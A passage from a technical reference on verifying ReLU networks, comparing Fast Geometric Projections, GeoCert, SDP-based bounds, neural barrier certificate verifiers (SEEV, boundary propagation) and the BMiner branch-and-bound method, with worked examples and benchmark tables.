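A solver can also avoid bisection by directly minimising the distance to a misclassified input. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) tested this by extending Marabou, a complete verifier. The direct version outperformed bisection with Marabou on three of four sets of benchmarks, which included other optimisation problems as well as robust radii. It also solved more of the ACAS Xu queries than a mixed-integer solver, which did better on the digit classifiers.

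## Fast geometric projections: a cheaper frontier search that may answer "unknown"

Fast Geometric Projections (FGP), which Fromherz and colleagues published in 2020, explores linear regions much as GeoCert does but solves no convex programs. Instead, it uses one short formula to compute the distance to the whole hyperplane that contains a facet. As a result, FGP sometimes returns "unknown" where GeoCert would eventually find the answer.

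### The algorithm

FGP takes a ReLU network, an example x₀ and a radius ε. Within one linear region, the input to every neuron is an affine function w · x + b of the network's input, and so is the margin against each rival class. Setting such a function to zero gives a hyperplane. We can call it a switching hyperplane if the function belongs to a neuron, and a decision hyperplane if it is a margin. The Euclidean distance from x₀ to the hyperplane is

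|w · x₀ + b| / ‖w‖.

The point on the hyperplane nearest to x₀, called its projection, has an equally simple formula. The coefficients w and b depend only on the region's on/off pattern, and FGP computes them by backpropagation, the same routine that computes gradients during training.

1. Put the region that contains x₀ in a queue.
2. Take a region from the queue and find its decision hyperplanes within ε of x₀. Run the network on the projection onto each one. If the projection gets a different class, or lies exactly on the decision boundary, return "unsafe". If it gets the same class as x₀, return "unknown".
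3. For each switching hyperplane within ε, flip that neuron and add the resulting region to the queue, unless the search has already seen it.
4. Go back to step 2. When the queue is empty, return "safe".

Unlike GeoCert, FGP can visit regions in any order because it must check every region within a fixed radius. A graphics processor can therefore handle a batch of regions at once, which made large searches up to twice as fast.

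### Why "safe" is sound

A facet is part of its hyperplane, so the distance to the hyperplane is never greater than the distance to the facet. FGP may therefore include facets farther away than ε, but it cannot miss one within ε.

Suppose, for contradiction, that FGP returns "safe" although some input p within ε of x₀ is misclassified. Every point on the straight line from x₀ to p is also within ε of x₀. Whenever the line enters a new region, it crosses a switching hyperplane within that distance, so FGP adds the region to its queue. FGP therefore visits every region along the line, including the one where the margin first reaches zero. That point lies on a decision hyperplane, which is therefore within ε of x₀. FGP would have inspected that hyperplane and returned "unsafe" or "unknown", which contradicts the "safe" verdict.

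The line may also pass through a corner where several neurons switch at once. FGP flips only one neuron at a time, but it can still cross there. All of these neurons have an input of zero at the corner, so flipping one does not change the values of the others at that point. Their hyperplanes still pass through the corner, and FGP can flip them one after another.

Some of the patterns along the way may contain no inputs, and FGP never checks for this. Suppose one neuron is on for x < 0.1 and another for x < 0.2. Starting from x₀ = 0 with ε = 0.3, FGP queues the pattern in which only the second neuron is off, although no x is both below 0.1 and at least 0.2. Such a pattern cannot cause a false "unsafe", because FGP runs the real network on every projection, but it can cause an unnecessary "unknown".

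### An "unknown" for a robust example

For the earlier margin g(x, y) = 0.4 − y + ReLU(0.3 − x), with the origin as the example, the true robust radius is 0.5, so the correct answer for a radius of 0.45 is "safe".

In the region that contains the origin, g = 0.7 − x − y. The decision hyperplane x + y = 0.7 is out of reach, about 0.495 away. The switching hyperplane x = 0.3 is within reach, so FGP enters the second region, where g = 0.4 − y. Here the decision hyperplane is y = 0.4, at distance 0.4, and the origin's projection onto it is (0, 0.4). But this point lies in the first region, where the neuron is on, and its true margin is 0.3. FGP has found a decision hyperplane within reach but no counterexample, so it returns "unknown".

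FGP returns "safe" for g at every radius below 0.4 and "unknown" at every radius above 0.4. The network is unsafe at radii above 0.5, but FGP tests only two points, (0, 0.4) and (0.35, 0.35), and both have positive margins.

FGP gives a definite answer at the same radius for the other margin from earlier, h(x, y) = 0.7 − x − y − ReLU(x − 0.3). In the second region of h, the decision hyperplane is 2x + y = 1, about 0.447 from the origin. The origin's projection onto it, (0.4, 0.2), lies in that region and has a margin of zero, so FGP correctly returns "unsafe".

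On images, FGP also returns "unknown" when a projection would need a pixel darker than black or brighter than white, because such a projection is not a valid counterexample.

Fromherz and colleagues reduce the number of "unknown" verdicts by continuing the search after an inconclusive projection. If a later projection is misclassified, the search returns "unsafe", and otherwise it still returns "unknown". On four digit classifiers, each tested on 100 images, "unknown" verdicts fell from 40 to 15. Some of the other 25 may have become timeouts, but this can't be checked because the paper does not give the number of timeouts for the basic version.

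FGP can also compute a lower bound on the robust radius if it handles the nearest hyperplane first, as GeoCert does with facets. For g, this bound is 0.4, while GeoCert computes the exact radius of 0.5. On a clothing classifier with three layers of 1,000 neurons, FGP's average bound after 60 seconds was 0.083. FastLin, a bound-propagation method, took less than two seconds, but its bound was only 0.021.

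### The 2020 experiments

The main experiments used Euclidean distance, 100 test images per network and a limit of 120 seconds per image. The radius was 0.25 for digits and clothing. The table compares GeoCert with the version of FGP that continues after an inconclusive projection.

| Hidden layers | FGP: safe / unsafe / unknown / timeout | GeoCert: safe / unsafe / timeout | Median time, FGP | Median time, GeoCert |
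|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 × 20 | 87 / 8 / 4 / 1 | 82 / 9 / 9 | 0.012 s | 10.99 s |
| Digits, 6 × 20 | 79 / 9 / 5 / 7 | 49 / 9 / 42 | 0.174 s | 78.93 s |
| Digits, 9 × 20 | 44 / 16 / 3 / 37 | 10 / 10 / 80 | 7.389 s | over 120 s |
| Digits, 3 × 40 | 54 / 6 / 3 / 37 | 16 / 11 / 73 | 6.712 s | over 120 s |
| Clothing, 4 × 200 | 81 / 14 / 4 / 1 | 45 / 14 / 41 | 0.025 s | 54.85 s |
| Clothing, 6 × 200 | 66 / 12 / 3 / 19 | 28 / 5 / 67 | 0.087 s | over 120 s |
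| Clothing, 20 × 100 | 86 / 7 / 7 / 0 | 42 / 8 / 50 | 0.057 s | over 120 s |

Where both medians are known, FGP was between about 450 and 2,200 times faster than GeoCert. In tests by Lim and colleagues, LayerCert was at most 6.5 times faster than GeoCert, so it would probably still have been slower than FGP.

A mixed-integer solver finished 67 images on the smallest digit classifier and none on the others. This reverses a 2019 result from Jordan and colleagues, in which such a solver was faster than GeoCert. The smaller radius may explain the change, since GeoCert can stop at 0.25 here but had to search out to an average of about 1.6 in 2019.

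Fromherz and colleagues write that FGP matched GeoCert wherever GeoCert finished, except on three unsafe images for the 3 × 40 digit classifier. Their counts imply that FGP missed at least five, because GeoCert found 11 unsafe images on that network and FGP found 6.

Training affected timeouts more than network size did. The clothing classifier with 2,000 hidden neurons had no timeouts, while the 3 × 40 digit classifier, with 120 hidden neurons, had 37. Fromherz and colleagues trained the clothing classifiers with a method that pushes both kinds of hyperplane away from the training images, which leaves fewer regions near those images. The digit classifiers had ordinary adversarial training, which aims to move only the decision boundary.

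They also tested a convolutional classifier for small colour images at radius 0.1, trained so that its neurons rarely switch. FGP settled all 100 images, with a median time of 0.058 seconds, and returned "safe" for 86 of them, but the classifier was right on only 27 of those 86. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that this kind of certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

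### How an incomplete method can settle more cases

Under a time limit, an incomplete verifier settles more cases than a complete one if its timeouts and "unknown" verdicts together are fewer than the complete verifier's timeouts. On the seven networks in the table, FGP settled 569 of the 700 images and GeoCert settled 338. FGP timed out on 102 images and returned "unknown" on 29, while GeoCert timed out on 362.

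The ranking depends on the time limit. With more time, GeoCert would eventually decide every image, except any whose robust radius is exactly ε, but FGP's 29 "unknown" answers would remain.

In a second experiment, on easier queries, the complete tools settled more images than FGP. The experiment used six networks and a radius of 0.01, with distance measured as the largest change to any pixel. GeoCert settled 594 of the 600 images within 120 seconds. ERAN, which tries an over-approximation first and then falls back on an exact solver, settled all 600. FGP settled 555. It was usually the fastest of the three, but the complete tools timed out so rarely that its speed could not offset its 38 "unknown" verdicts.

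FGP was particularly weak on unsafe images in this experiment, finding 14 of the 35 that ERAN found. With this distance, a hyperplane can have many nearest points, and FGP picks one arbitrarily. For g, every point (x, 0.4) with x between −0.4 and 0.4 is equally close to the origin. The points with x ≥ 0.3 lie on the decision boundary and count as counterexamples, while the rest are correctly classified. At a radius of 0.45, FGP therefore returns "unsafe" or "unknown" depending on which point it picks.

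Fromherz and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by calling an exact solver only when a projection is inconclusive, which could keep most of the speed. For g at Euclidean radius 0.45, solving a single convex program would show that the nearest point of the facet on y = 0.4 is (0.3, 0.4), at distance 0.5. FGP could then discard that hyperplane, empty its queue and return "safe". The paper does not test this version.

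### How current verifiers compare

These speed comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, because verifiers for Euclidean distance have changed a lot since 2020. One line of work uses semidefinite programming, which is convex optimisation over matrices that can represent how neurons vary together. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) also sorts images into robust, not robust and unknown, and reports very few unknowns at small radii. The method is precise but slow. In a later test on a small digit classifier, it proved 53% of images robust, close to the upper bound of 54% found by an attack, but took about 18 minutes per image.

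Bound-propagation tools such as α-CROWN are much faster but lose precision on Euclidean balls. They bound each ReLU with lines that are valid on a box containing the ball. In n dimensions, the corners of this box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times for a 784-pixel image.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loss with −ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) on a disc of radius 1. The true minimum is −√2, about −1.41. Lines that are valid on the surrounding square give a lower bound of −1.71. The method keeps the slopes but uses semidefinite programming to shift the lines until they fit the disc, which gives −1.41.

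They tested the method on a colour-image classifier with 65,546 neurons, at a radius of about 0.03. Verified accuracy, the share of images both correctly classified and proved robust, was 63.5% with their method and 5% with β-CROWN, a branch and bound tool limited to 300 seconds per image. But Chiu and colleagues had trained this network to have a small Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers alone gave a verified accuracy of 47.5% in about a second.

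Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, extend the approach to networks without this special training. Their bound tracks how each layer stretches and rotates the ball. The table gives verified accuracy on those networks, with a limit of 150 seconds per image for the branch-and-bound tools. BICCOS is a version of β-CROWN with cutting planes.

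| Network | Radius | Limit set by attacks | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS | New bound | New bound with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98% | 42% | 30.5% | 69% | 86.5% |
| Digits, CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% | 3.5% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| Colour images, CNN-small NOR | 0.03 | 75.5% | 34.5% | 25% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| Colour images, CNN-A-Adv | 0.13 | 63.5% | 9% | 13.5% | 39.5% | 49% |
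| Colour images, CNN-A-Adv4 | 0.13 | 53% | 14.5% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

The second row uses the same radius as FGP's digit experiments. At that radius, the new bound with branch and bound reached 96.5%, averaging seven seconds per image. FGP's verified accuracy was 51% on the 3 × 40 digit classifier, and attacks showed that it could be at most 89%. The networks and hardware differ, and neither of the two recent papers compares its method with FGP or GeoCert, so nobody has measured the gap directly.

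The new bound is incomplete on its own, but it achieved higher verified accuracy than β-CROWN and BICCOS on all 14 networks in the 2026 paper, including nine with small Lipschitz constants. Adding branch and bound raised verified accuracy further on 13 of the 14, since a tighter bound can resolve subproblems after fewer splits.

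## Neural barrier certificates: checking only the linear regions on the edge of the safe set

GeoCert and FGP search linear regions outwards from one example. Verifiers for neural barrier certificates instead follow the edge of a controller's safe set, the set of states in which a moving system should stay, and skip every region that the edge does not cross. If the equations for the system's motion are accurate, a successful check proves that the system never reaches an unsafe state, though it proves nothing about a classifier's robustness.

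### The three barrier conditions

Suppose that a system in state x moves with velocity f(x). A barrier certificate is a function h that gives each state a number, and the safe set contains the states with h(x) ≥ 0. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, state three conditions that h must meet:

1. The safe set contains every starting state.
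2. The safe set contains no unsafe state.
3. A system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

Control theorists call the third condition positive invariance. In a neural barrier certificate, h is a network with a single output. The verifier analyses this network, whether or not the controller is also a network.

A state that moves continuously cannot leave the safe set without crossing its edge, so a verifier can establish positive invariance by checking the edge alone. By Nagumo's theorem, it only needs to show that the velocity does not point out of the set at any state where h is zero.

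The velocity may run along the edge, but only if f is locally Lipschitz. Otherwise, a system can leave the safe set from a point where its velocity is zero. For example, if the safe set is x ≤ 0 and the velocity is √|x|, the velocity is zero at the edge, but a system that starts there can leave along the path x = t²/4.

The other two conditions can also be checked at the edge, together with a few test points. If the starting set is in one piece, does not touch the edge and contains a state with h > 0, it lies entirely inside the safe set. An unsafe set in one piece lies entirely outside if it does not touch the edge and contains a state with h < 0. The earlier certificate B(x) = 1 − x² needs two test points for its unsafe set |x| ≥ 2, because that set has two pieces. Neither piece touches the edge, and B is −3 at both x = 2 and x = −2, so both pieces are outside.

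### Corners, and systems with a control input

Within one linear region, h(x) = w · x + b for fixed w and b. As the system moves, h changes at the rate w · f(x), so the verifier must show that w · f(x) ≥ 0 at every point of the edge inside the region. Where regions meet, h has a kink and no single w applies. Some earlier verifiers assigned the ReLU a derivative at zero and used the theorem for smooth functions, but Ren and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover this case.

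*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives exact conditions that include the kinks. The systems it covers have velocity f(x) + g(x)u, where u is a control input such as a steering command. The certificate is valid if, at every state on the edge, some permitted u keeps the system in the safe set.

One of their examples shows why the kinks matter. The certificate is h(x, y) = 1 − |x| − |y|, so the safe set is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin. The system moves according to

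dx/dt = x + u, dy/dt = −x + 5y,

and u can be any number. On the upper right side of the diamond, h does not decrease if u ≤ −5y. On the upper left side, it does not decrease if u ≥ 5y − 2x. Every state on either side has a suitable u, so a check that omits the corners would accept the certificate. But at the top corner (0, 1), the two sides require u ≤ −5 and u ≥ 5. No input satisfies both, and the system moves upwards out of the diamond at speed 5 whatever the controller does.

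The 2023 method therefore also checks the intersections of regions. At each one, some permitted input must send the system into one of the regions that meet there, without decreasing h in that region. If m regions meet at a point, the method may have to consider up to 2ᵐ − 1 combinations of them.

To find the regions on the edge, the method divides the state space into a grid and bounds h on every cell. It keeps the cells where h might be zero, uses interval arithmetic to list the on/off patterns that might occur in them, and discards the impossible patterns with linear programs. The grid can make this step slow, as can loose interval bounds in deeper networks. For a model of a drone avoiding a tree trunk, a network with one layer of 96 neurons had 3,943 regions on the edge, and verification took 65 seconds. A network with two layers of 48 neurons had 3,754, but verification took 3,207 seconds,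 almost all of it spent finding the regions.

Checking that a safe input exists is less restrictive than checking one fixed controller. At one state near the edge in the drone example, the ordinary controller would make h fall at a rate of 1.30, whereas an input of zero would make it rise slightly. The certificate can still be valid, and a safety filter can use it to override the ordinary controller only where necessary.

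### Following the edge from region to region

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, replaced the grid with a search that stays on the edge. The search works as follows.

1. Take a starting state where h is positive and an unsafe state where it is negative. Somewhere on the line between them h is zero, and repeated halving finds a region that the edge crosses.
2. For each neuron, use a linear program to check whether this region contains a state where h and the neuron's input are both zero. If so, the edge reaches the border where that neuron switches.
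3. Flip the neuron to get the neighbouring region. If a second linear program confirms that the edge crosses this region too, add it to the queue.
4. Repeat for every region in the queue until it is empty.

This is the earlier traversal of all linear regions, restricted to those on the zero surface. It skips regions that lie entirely inside or outside the safe set.

SEEV then checks the regions it has found and their intersections. It tries simple sufficient conditions first and solves the harder problems only when these fail. For example, if w · f(x) is positive for every region that meets at an intersection, an input of zero is enough. In nine of the paper's eleven timed cases, checking the intersections took no measurable time.

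The table compares SEEV with the 2023 method on one network for each system. Darboux is a standard polynomial benchmark, the spacecraft must keep its distance from another satellite, and hi-ord₈ is a linear system.

| System | State dimensions | Hidden layers | Regions on the edge | SEEV | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 × 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
| Drone and tree | 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
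| Spacecraft | 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 298.7 s |
| hi-ord₈ | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 hours |

The number of dimensions alone does not explain the last result, because Zhang and colleagues (2023) verified two single-hidden-layer networks on hi-ord₈, one in 4 seconds and the other in 35.

SEEV also adds the states that fail its checks to the training data. In tests on Darboux and hi-ord₈, 12 of 24 training runs produced a certificate that passed, compared with 1 of 24 without this feedback.

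### Why systems without a control input need no separate corner check

Ren and colleagues proved a simpler condition for systems with no control input. The safe set is positively invariant if and only if w · f(x) ≥ 0 at every edge state of every valid region, including states on the region's border. A region is valid if the part of the edge it contains has one dimension fewer than the state space, so a region that only touches the edge at a corner is not valid. The theorem also assumes that h is zero only on the edge of the safe set, so h cannot be zero throughout a region.

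This condition may look too strict at an inward-pointing corner. Take h(x, y) = max(x, y), whose safe set is the plane minus its lower-left quadrant. At the origin, a velocity of (1, −1) leads into the safe set because x becomes positive, but it violates the inequality for the region where h = y because y decreases.

The violation is real because f is continuous. At the nearby edge state (−0.01, 0), the velocity is still close to (1, −1). From there, y immediately becomes negative while x is still negative, so the system leaves the safe set. An edge state that violates any valid region's inequality therefore disproves invariance. If every inequality holds, the velocity at each corner satisfies the inequalities of all the valid regions that meet there, so no combinations need checking.

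The diamond example shows why this does not extend to systems where the verifier may choose u. Each side can be safe with a different input, and the same input need not work for both at the corner. But if an engineer fixes a locally Lipschitz controller in advance, the system has no free input and the simpler condition applies.

Ren and colleagues search for valid regions with a method they call boundary propagation. It starts from a point on the edge, as SEEV does, but crosses facets slightly differently. For each facet of a region, the algorithm solves a linear program to find a state on that facet where h is zero. If there is one, it lists all the on/off patterns possible at that state and keeps those that belong to valid regions.

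The final check in each region depends on f:

- If f is linear, a linear program finds the exact minimum of w · f(x), which proves or disproves the inequality.
- If f is nonlinear, a local optimiser first looks for a state where w · f(x) is negative. Finding one disproves invariance.
- If the optimiser finds none, the solver dReal tries to prove that none exists. Its proofs are sound, but it allows a small numerical error when it reports a possible violation, so that answer is inconclusive.

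For polynomial systems, an exact solver could replace dReal and make the check complete.

### What the 2025 experiments found

Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates for four systems. They proved 17 valid and disproved the other seven. The 2023 method proved only five valid, all for the two-dimensional system, returned "unknown" for 13 and ran out of memory on six. The table gives two networks for each system.

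| System | State dimensions | Hidden neurons | Valid regions | Boundary propagation | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 32 | 48 | valid, 3.9 s | valid, 24.1 s |
| Arch3 | 2 | 96 + 96 | 348 | invalid, 774 s | unknown, 1,645 s |
| Complex | 3 | 96 | 2,584 | valid, 470 s | unknown, 1,377 s |
| Complex | 3 | 96 + 96 | 15,558 | valid, 19,686 s | out of memory |
| Linear4d | 4 | 48 | 8,762 | valid, 9,993 s | out of memory |
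| Linear4d | 4 | 24 + 24 | 11,522 | invalid, 22,571 s | out of memory |
| Decay | 6 | 8 + 8 | 687 | valid, 348 s | unknown, 4,381 s |
| Decay | 6 | 12 + 12 | 7,728 | invalid, 31,113 s | out of memory |

Boundary propagation was faster in every case that both programs finished, except for an Arch3 network with 128 neurons, where it took 205 seconds and the other program took 198. Ren and colleagues describe boundary propagation as the first method that can disprove a ReLU barrier certificate, although SEEV already used failing states as counterexamples during training.

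The experiments did not compare boundary propagation with SEEV, which had already replaced the grid with a search along the edge. The results therefore do not show how much of the improvement comes from the new condition. On six-dimensional systems, with the largest network timed for each method, SEEV took about 0.01 seconds per region and boundary propagation took about 4. The systems and computers differ, but a gap this wide suggests that boundary propagation could be made much faster. Almost all of its time goes into finding regions. For the last network in the table, checking the inequality took 13 of the 31,113 seconds.

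Decay is also easier to check than its six dimensions suggest. Its velocity is −x(1 + ‖x‖²), so every path leads straight to the origin. On the edge, w · x = −b, which gives

w · f(x) = −(w · x)(1 + ‖x‖²) = b(1 + ‖x‖²).

Checking the sign of b is therefore enough for the whole region, and no solver is needed. For a Decay network with one layer of 20 neurons, Ren and colleagues ran dReal on these inequalities for 725 seconds.

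### When the edge has more than one piece

A search that moves only between neighbouring regions cannot cross between disconnected pieces of the edge. Ren and colleagues prove that boundary propagation finds every valid region if the edge is connected, but their method doesn't check whether it is. They also remark that one connected piece of the safe set is enough for safety, and that the search finds the complete edge of such a piece. The second claim is false when the piece has a hole, because the edge of the hole is not connected to the outer edge.

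The following example is this reference's own and appears in none of the three papers. In the plane, let r be the larger of |x| and |y|, and let

h = min(2 − r, r − 1).

A ReLU network can compute this function exactly. The safe set is a square ring between r = 1 and r = 2. It is in one piece, but its edge is two separate squares. Let the velocity at each point be f(x, y) = (−x, −y), which points directly towards the origin.

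Suppose the search starts at (2, 0) on the outer square. In that region h = 2 − x, so w = (−1, 0), the velocity is (−2, 0), and w · f = 2. The edge leaves the region at the corners (2, 2) and (2, −2), where the search crosses into the regions for the top and bottom sides. The search then reaches the left side and stops. All four sides pass, so the algorithm reports that the ring is positively invariant.

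But on the right side of the inner square, h = x − 1, so w = (1, 0). The velocity at (1, 0) is (−1, 0), so w · f = −1. A point that starts at (1.5, 0) leaves the ring through this side after about 0.41 units of time.

The system may be safe despite the false result. If the unsafe states all lie beyond the outer square, the system is safe because nothing can cross that square from the inside. If they lie in the hole, a search along the line from a starting state to an unsafe state begins on the inner square and finds the violation.

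Reversing the motion produces a false proof of safety. The velocity is now (x, y), directly away from the origin. The starting states form a disc of radius 0.2 around (1.5, 0), and all states with r > 2.5 are unsafe. If the search picks the unsafe state (−3, 0) and the starting state (1.5, 0), their midpoint (−0.75, 0) is in the hole, where h is negative, so it replaces the unsafe state. Further halving leads to (1, 0) on the inner square.

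Every check on the inner square passes. The velocity points into the ring, neither the starting set nor the unsafe set touches the square, and both test points have the correct sign. The algorithm returns "safe", but a point that starts at (1.5, 0) reaches the unsafe set after about 0.51 units of time. If the search had picked (3, 0) instead, it would have started on the outer square and found the violation.

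SEEV makes a similar assumption. Zhang and colleagues define the edge as the connected piece that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and say that repeating the search for each piece of those two sets covers the general case. In the example, each set is already a single piece, so there is nothing to repeat, and the line between the sets can still lead to the wrong part of the edge.

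Starting from many random states would make this error less likely but not rule it out. The 2023 method rules it out within the state space its grid covers, because it bounds h on every cell, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Visiting every linear region would also find all the pieces.

Restricting the network's design is less promising. The edge is connected if the safe set and its complement are each in one piece, which Nguyen and colleagues' theorem can guarantee for narrow networks. But many controllers need a bounded safe set, and Beise and colleagues' theorem implies that such networks cannot have one.

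### How many regions the edge crosses

Counting hyperplanes gives a rough estimate of how much work a search along the edge saves. If the switching hyperplanes of N neurons in a single hidden layer are in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and no more than n meet at a point, they divide n-dimensional space into

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N hyperplanes.

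Suppose that the edge is one more hyperplane in general position. The others cut it into pieces just as they would cut a space of n − 1 dimensions, and each piece lies in a different region. The edge therefore crosses

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n − 1)

regions. With 20 neurons and two dimensions, this is 21 of 211 regions, or 10%. In ten dimensions it is 431,910 of 616,666, or 70%. In 20 dimensions the edge crosses all but one of the 1,048,576 regions, so skipping the rest saves almost nothing.

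The table compares the estimate with four trained networks that have one hidden layer. The first, third and fourth come from Ren and colleagues, and the second from SEEV.

| System | Dimensions | Neurons | Edge regions found | Edge regions estimated | All regions estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 128 | 188 | 129 | 8,257 |
| Drone and tree | 3 | 128 | 5,778 | 8,257 | 349,633 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 48 | 8,762 | 18,473 | 213,053 |
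| Decay | 6 | 20 | 7,087 | 21,700 | 60,460 |

The search visited between 2% and 12% of the estimated total number of linear regions, and the share was largest in six dimensions. Nobody counted all the regions of these networks, so the true shares could differ.

Trained networks can have more or fewer edge regions than the estimate. A real edge bends where neurons switch and may close around the safe set. A closed curve in the plane generally crosses a line an even number of times, which may explain why Arch3 has more edge regions than a single straight line would produce. In higher dimensions, many hyperplanes may miss a bounded edge, and training can leave hyperplanes nearly parallel or bunched together. In deeper networks, the switching surfaces also bend, so the formula no longer applies.

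Training can also reduce the number of edge regions. SEEV groups training states near the edge into clusters and penalises different on/off patterns within a cluster. For a spacecraft certificate with four layers of eight neurons, the strongest penalty cut the number of edge regions from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the part of the safe region that the certificate covered. For a larger spacecraft network with 16 neurons per layer, verification timed out without the penalty. A weak penalty left 204,175 edge regions and the strongest left 13,930. On one drone network, however, the strongest penalty cut the count from 40 to 13, but the certificate then covered about 6% less of the safe region.

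## Skipping subproblems in the branch-and-bound tree

Verifiers for barrier certificates skip linear regions away from the edge of a safe set. BMiner, a branch-and-bound verifier that Ren and colleagues published in 2026, instead skips many of the bounds that an ordinary run computes on the way to a proof. It still accounts for every input in the input set, so it works for any ReLU network, including those that fold their inputs.

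### The verdict boundary of a small tree

The depth of a subproblem is the number of neurons fixed so far. A path's verdict boundary is the depth at which the bound first succeeds. By definition, the bound is negative at every smaller depth and non-negative from the boundary on. The boundary is 0 if the bound already proves the original problem, and K + 1 if the path fixes all K neurons without a proof.

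In the earlier six-path example, ⟨3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2⟩, ordinary branch and bound computes 11 bounds, but the proof consists of only the six on the boundary.

Skipping subproblems can avoid just under half of the bound computations at best. A binary tree with n leaves has n − 1 subproblems above them, and the proof needs a bound for every leaf. Even a perfect search that skipped every subproblem above the leaves would compute n bounds instead of 2n − 1.

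### Two ways to search a path

Ordinary branch and bound moves down a path one split at a time. BMiner treats the bounds along the path as a nearly sorted list and searches for the first positive bound.

Exponential search doubles the depth until it finds a positive bound. It gets negative bounds at depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and a positive one at 32. A binary search then repeatedly halves the range between 16 and 32 until it reaches depth 20.

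Predictive search also uses the size of the bounds. If the bound is p₀ at the root and p at depth t, steady improvement would bring it to zero at depth

t · p₀ / (p₀ − p).

Suppose the bound starts at −1.95 and rises by 0.1 with each split. After one split it is −1.85, so the formula gives 19.5, which BMiner rounds up to 20. After 20 splits the bound is 0.05. If it were still negative, BMiner would use it to make a new prediction further down the tree.

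Once BMiner has a positive bound, it applies the formula again to look for an earlier boundary. In this example, the formula gives depth 20 again. The published pseudocode has no rule for stopping when the prediction repeats, so it would check depth 20 forever, but the program used in the experiments presumably has such a rule. A binary search between depths 1 and 20 then confirms the boundary.

| Method | Depths checked | Bounds computed |
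|---|---|---|
| Node by node | 0 to 20 | 21 |
| Exponential search | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, then 24, 20, 18, 19 | 11 |
| Predictive search | 0, 1, 20, then 11, 16, 18, 19 | 7 |

Exponential search does not help on short paths. If it splits the same neurons as the ordinary method in the six-path tree, it computes 12 bounds instead of 11. On the first path it checks depths 0, 1, 2 and 4 before returning to 3.

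### What happens to the branches it passes

To jump to depth 20, BMiner chooses 20 neurons and a state for each. The subproblem at the end of the path contains only the inputs that match all 20 choices. Any other input must differ from the choices at some neuron, and BMiner adds one subproblem to its queue for each place where the first difference could occur:

- neuron 1 is in the opposite state;
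- neuron 1 matches, but neuron 2 is in the opposite state;
- and so on, up to the case where neurons 1 to 19 match and neuron 20 is in the opposite state.

These 20 side branches and the end of the path together cover the whole input set. BMiner returns "safe" only after it has proved the end of the path and emptied the queue, so a "safe" answer is sound if the bounds are sound.

The search also terminates, because every side branch fixes at least one more neuron than the subproblem where the path began. If all K neurons are fixed and the bound is still negative, BMiner returns "unsafe". As in ordinary branch and bound, this is correct only if the bound is exact at that depth. If it is, BMiner is sound and complete.

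The side branches reduce the percentage saved over the whole tree. If each of the 20 side branches needs only one bound, the tree takes 41 bounds node by node, 31 with exponential search and 27 with predictive search. Exponential search therefore saves 24% on the tree, compared with 48% on the path, and predictive search saves 34%, compared with 67%.

BMiner looks for the exact boundary to avoid creating unnecessary side branches. Accepting the proof at depth 32 would be sound, but it would create 32 side branches instead of 20. The 12 extra branches would need at least 12 bounds, whereas the binary search needs only four.

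### When a split makes the bound worse

A split only removes inputs from a subproblem, so it cannot lower the true minimum of the margin. Some verifiers, such as Planet, guarantee that the computed bound never falls either. α,β-CROWN does not guarantee this, because it searches for new slopes in each subproblem and may find worse ones than before.

A bound that falls with depth can slow BMiner down without making it unsound. Suppose the bound is positive at depth 5, negative from 6 to 11, and positive again from 12. Exponential search skips depth 5 and ends at 12. BMiner then proves a smaller subproblem than necessary and creates seven more side branches, but it still covers every input.

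Ren and colleagues recorded α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound trees on five networks. On four of the networks, at least 97.4% of paths had a bound that never fell. On the fifth, a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, only 72.3% did.

That measure is strict, because one drop in the bound disqualifies a whole path, and a drop near the root disqualifies every path through it. Even on the fifth network, 96.6% of individual splits did not lower the bound. After about three quarters of the drops, the next split raised the bound above its level before the drop.

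### How much time BMiner saved

The experiments covered 500 local robustness problems, 100 for each of five networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Two networks classify digits (MNIST) and three classify small colour images (CIFAR-10). The table compares the predictive version's running time with α,β-CROWN's.

| Network | Paths where the bound never falls | Average change in time | Best case | Worst case |
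|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 × 256 | 98.1% | −29.2% | −44.7% | +13.0% |
| Digits, 4 × 256 | 72.3% | −17.9% | −34.2% | +16.7% |
| Colour images, base | 97.4% | −17.9% | −35.8% | +8.4% |
| Colour images, deep | 98.3% | −18.1% | −34.5% | +8.4% |
| Colour images, wide | 98.8% | −17.0% | −26.9% | +5.8% |

The upper end of the paper's headline saving of 17% to 30% therefore comes from the smallest network. The exponential version saved only about 4% on average.

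Falling bounds seem to have little effect on the average time BMiner saves. The 4 × 256 digit classifier has by far the most falling bounds, yet BMiner saved about as much time on it as on the colour-image networks. It also had the largest slowdown, but the next largest was on a network where the bound never fell along 98.1% of paths. Ren and colleagues attribute the slowdowns to predictions that overshoot the boundary.

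Most of the benefit comes from long paths. On the deep and wide colour-image networks, the predictive version took about as long on the median path as a node-by-node, depth-first search, although the paper describes this as a consistent improvement. On some paths, it was more than five times faster.

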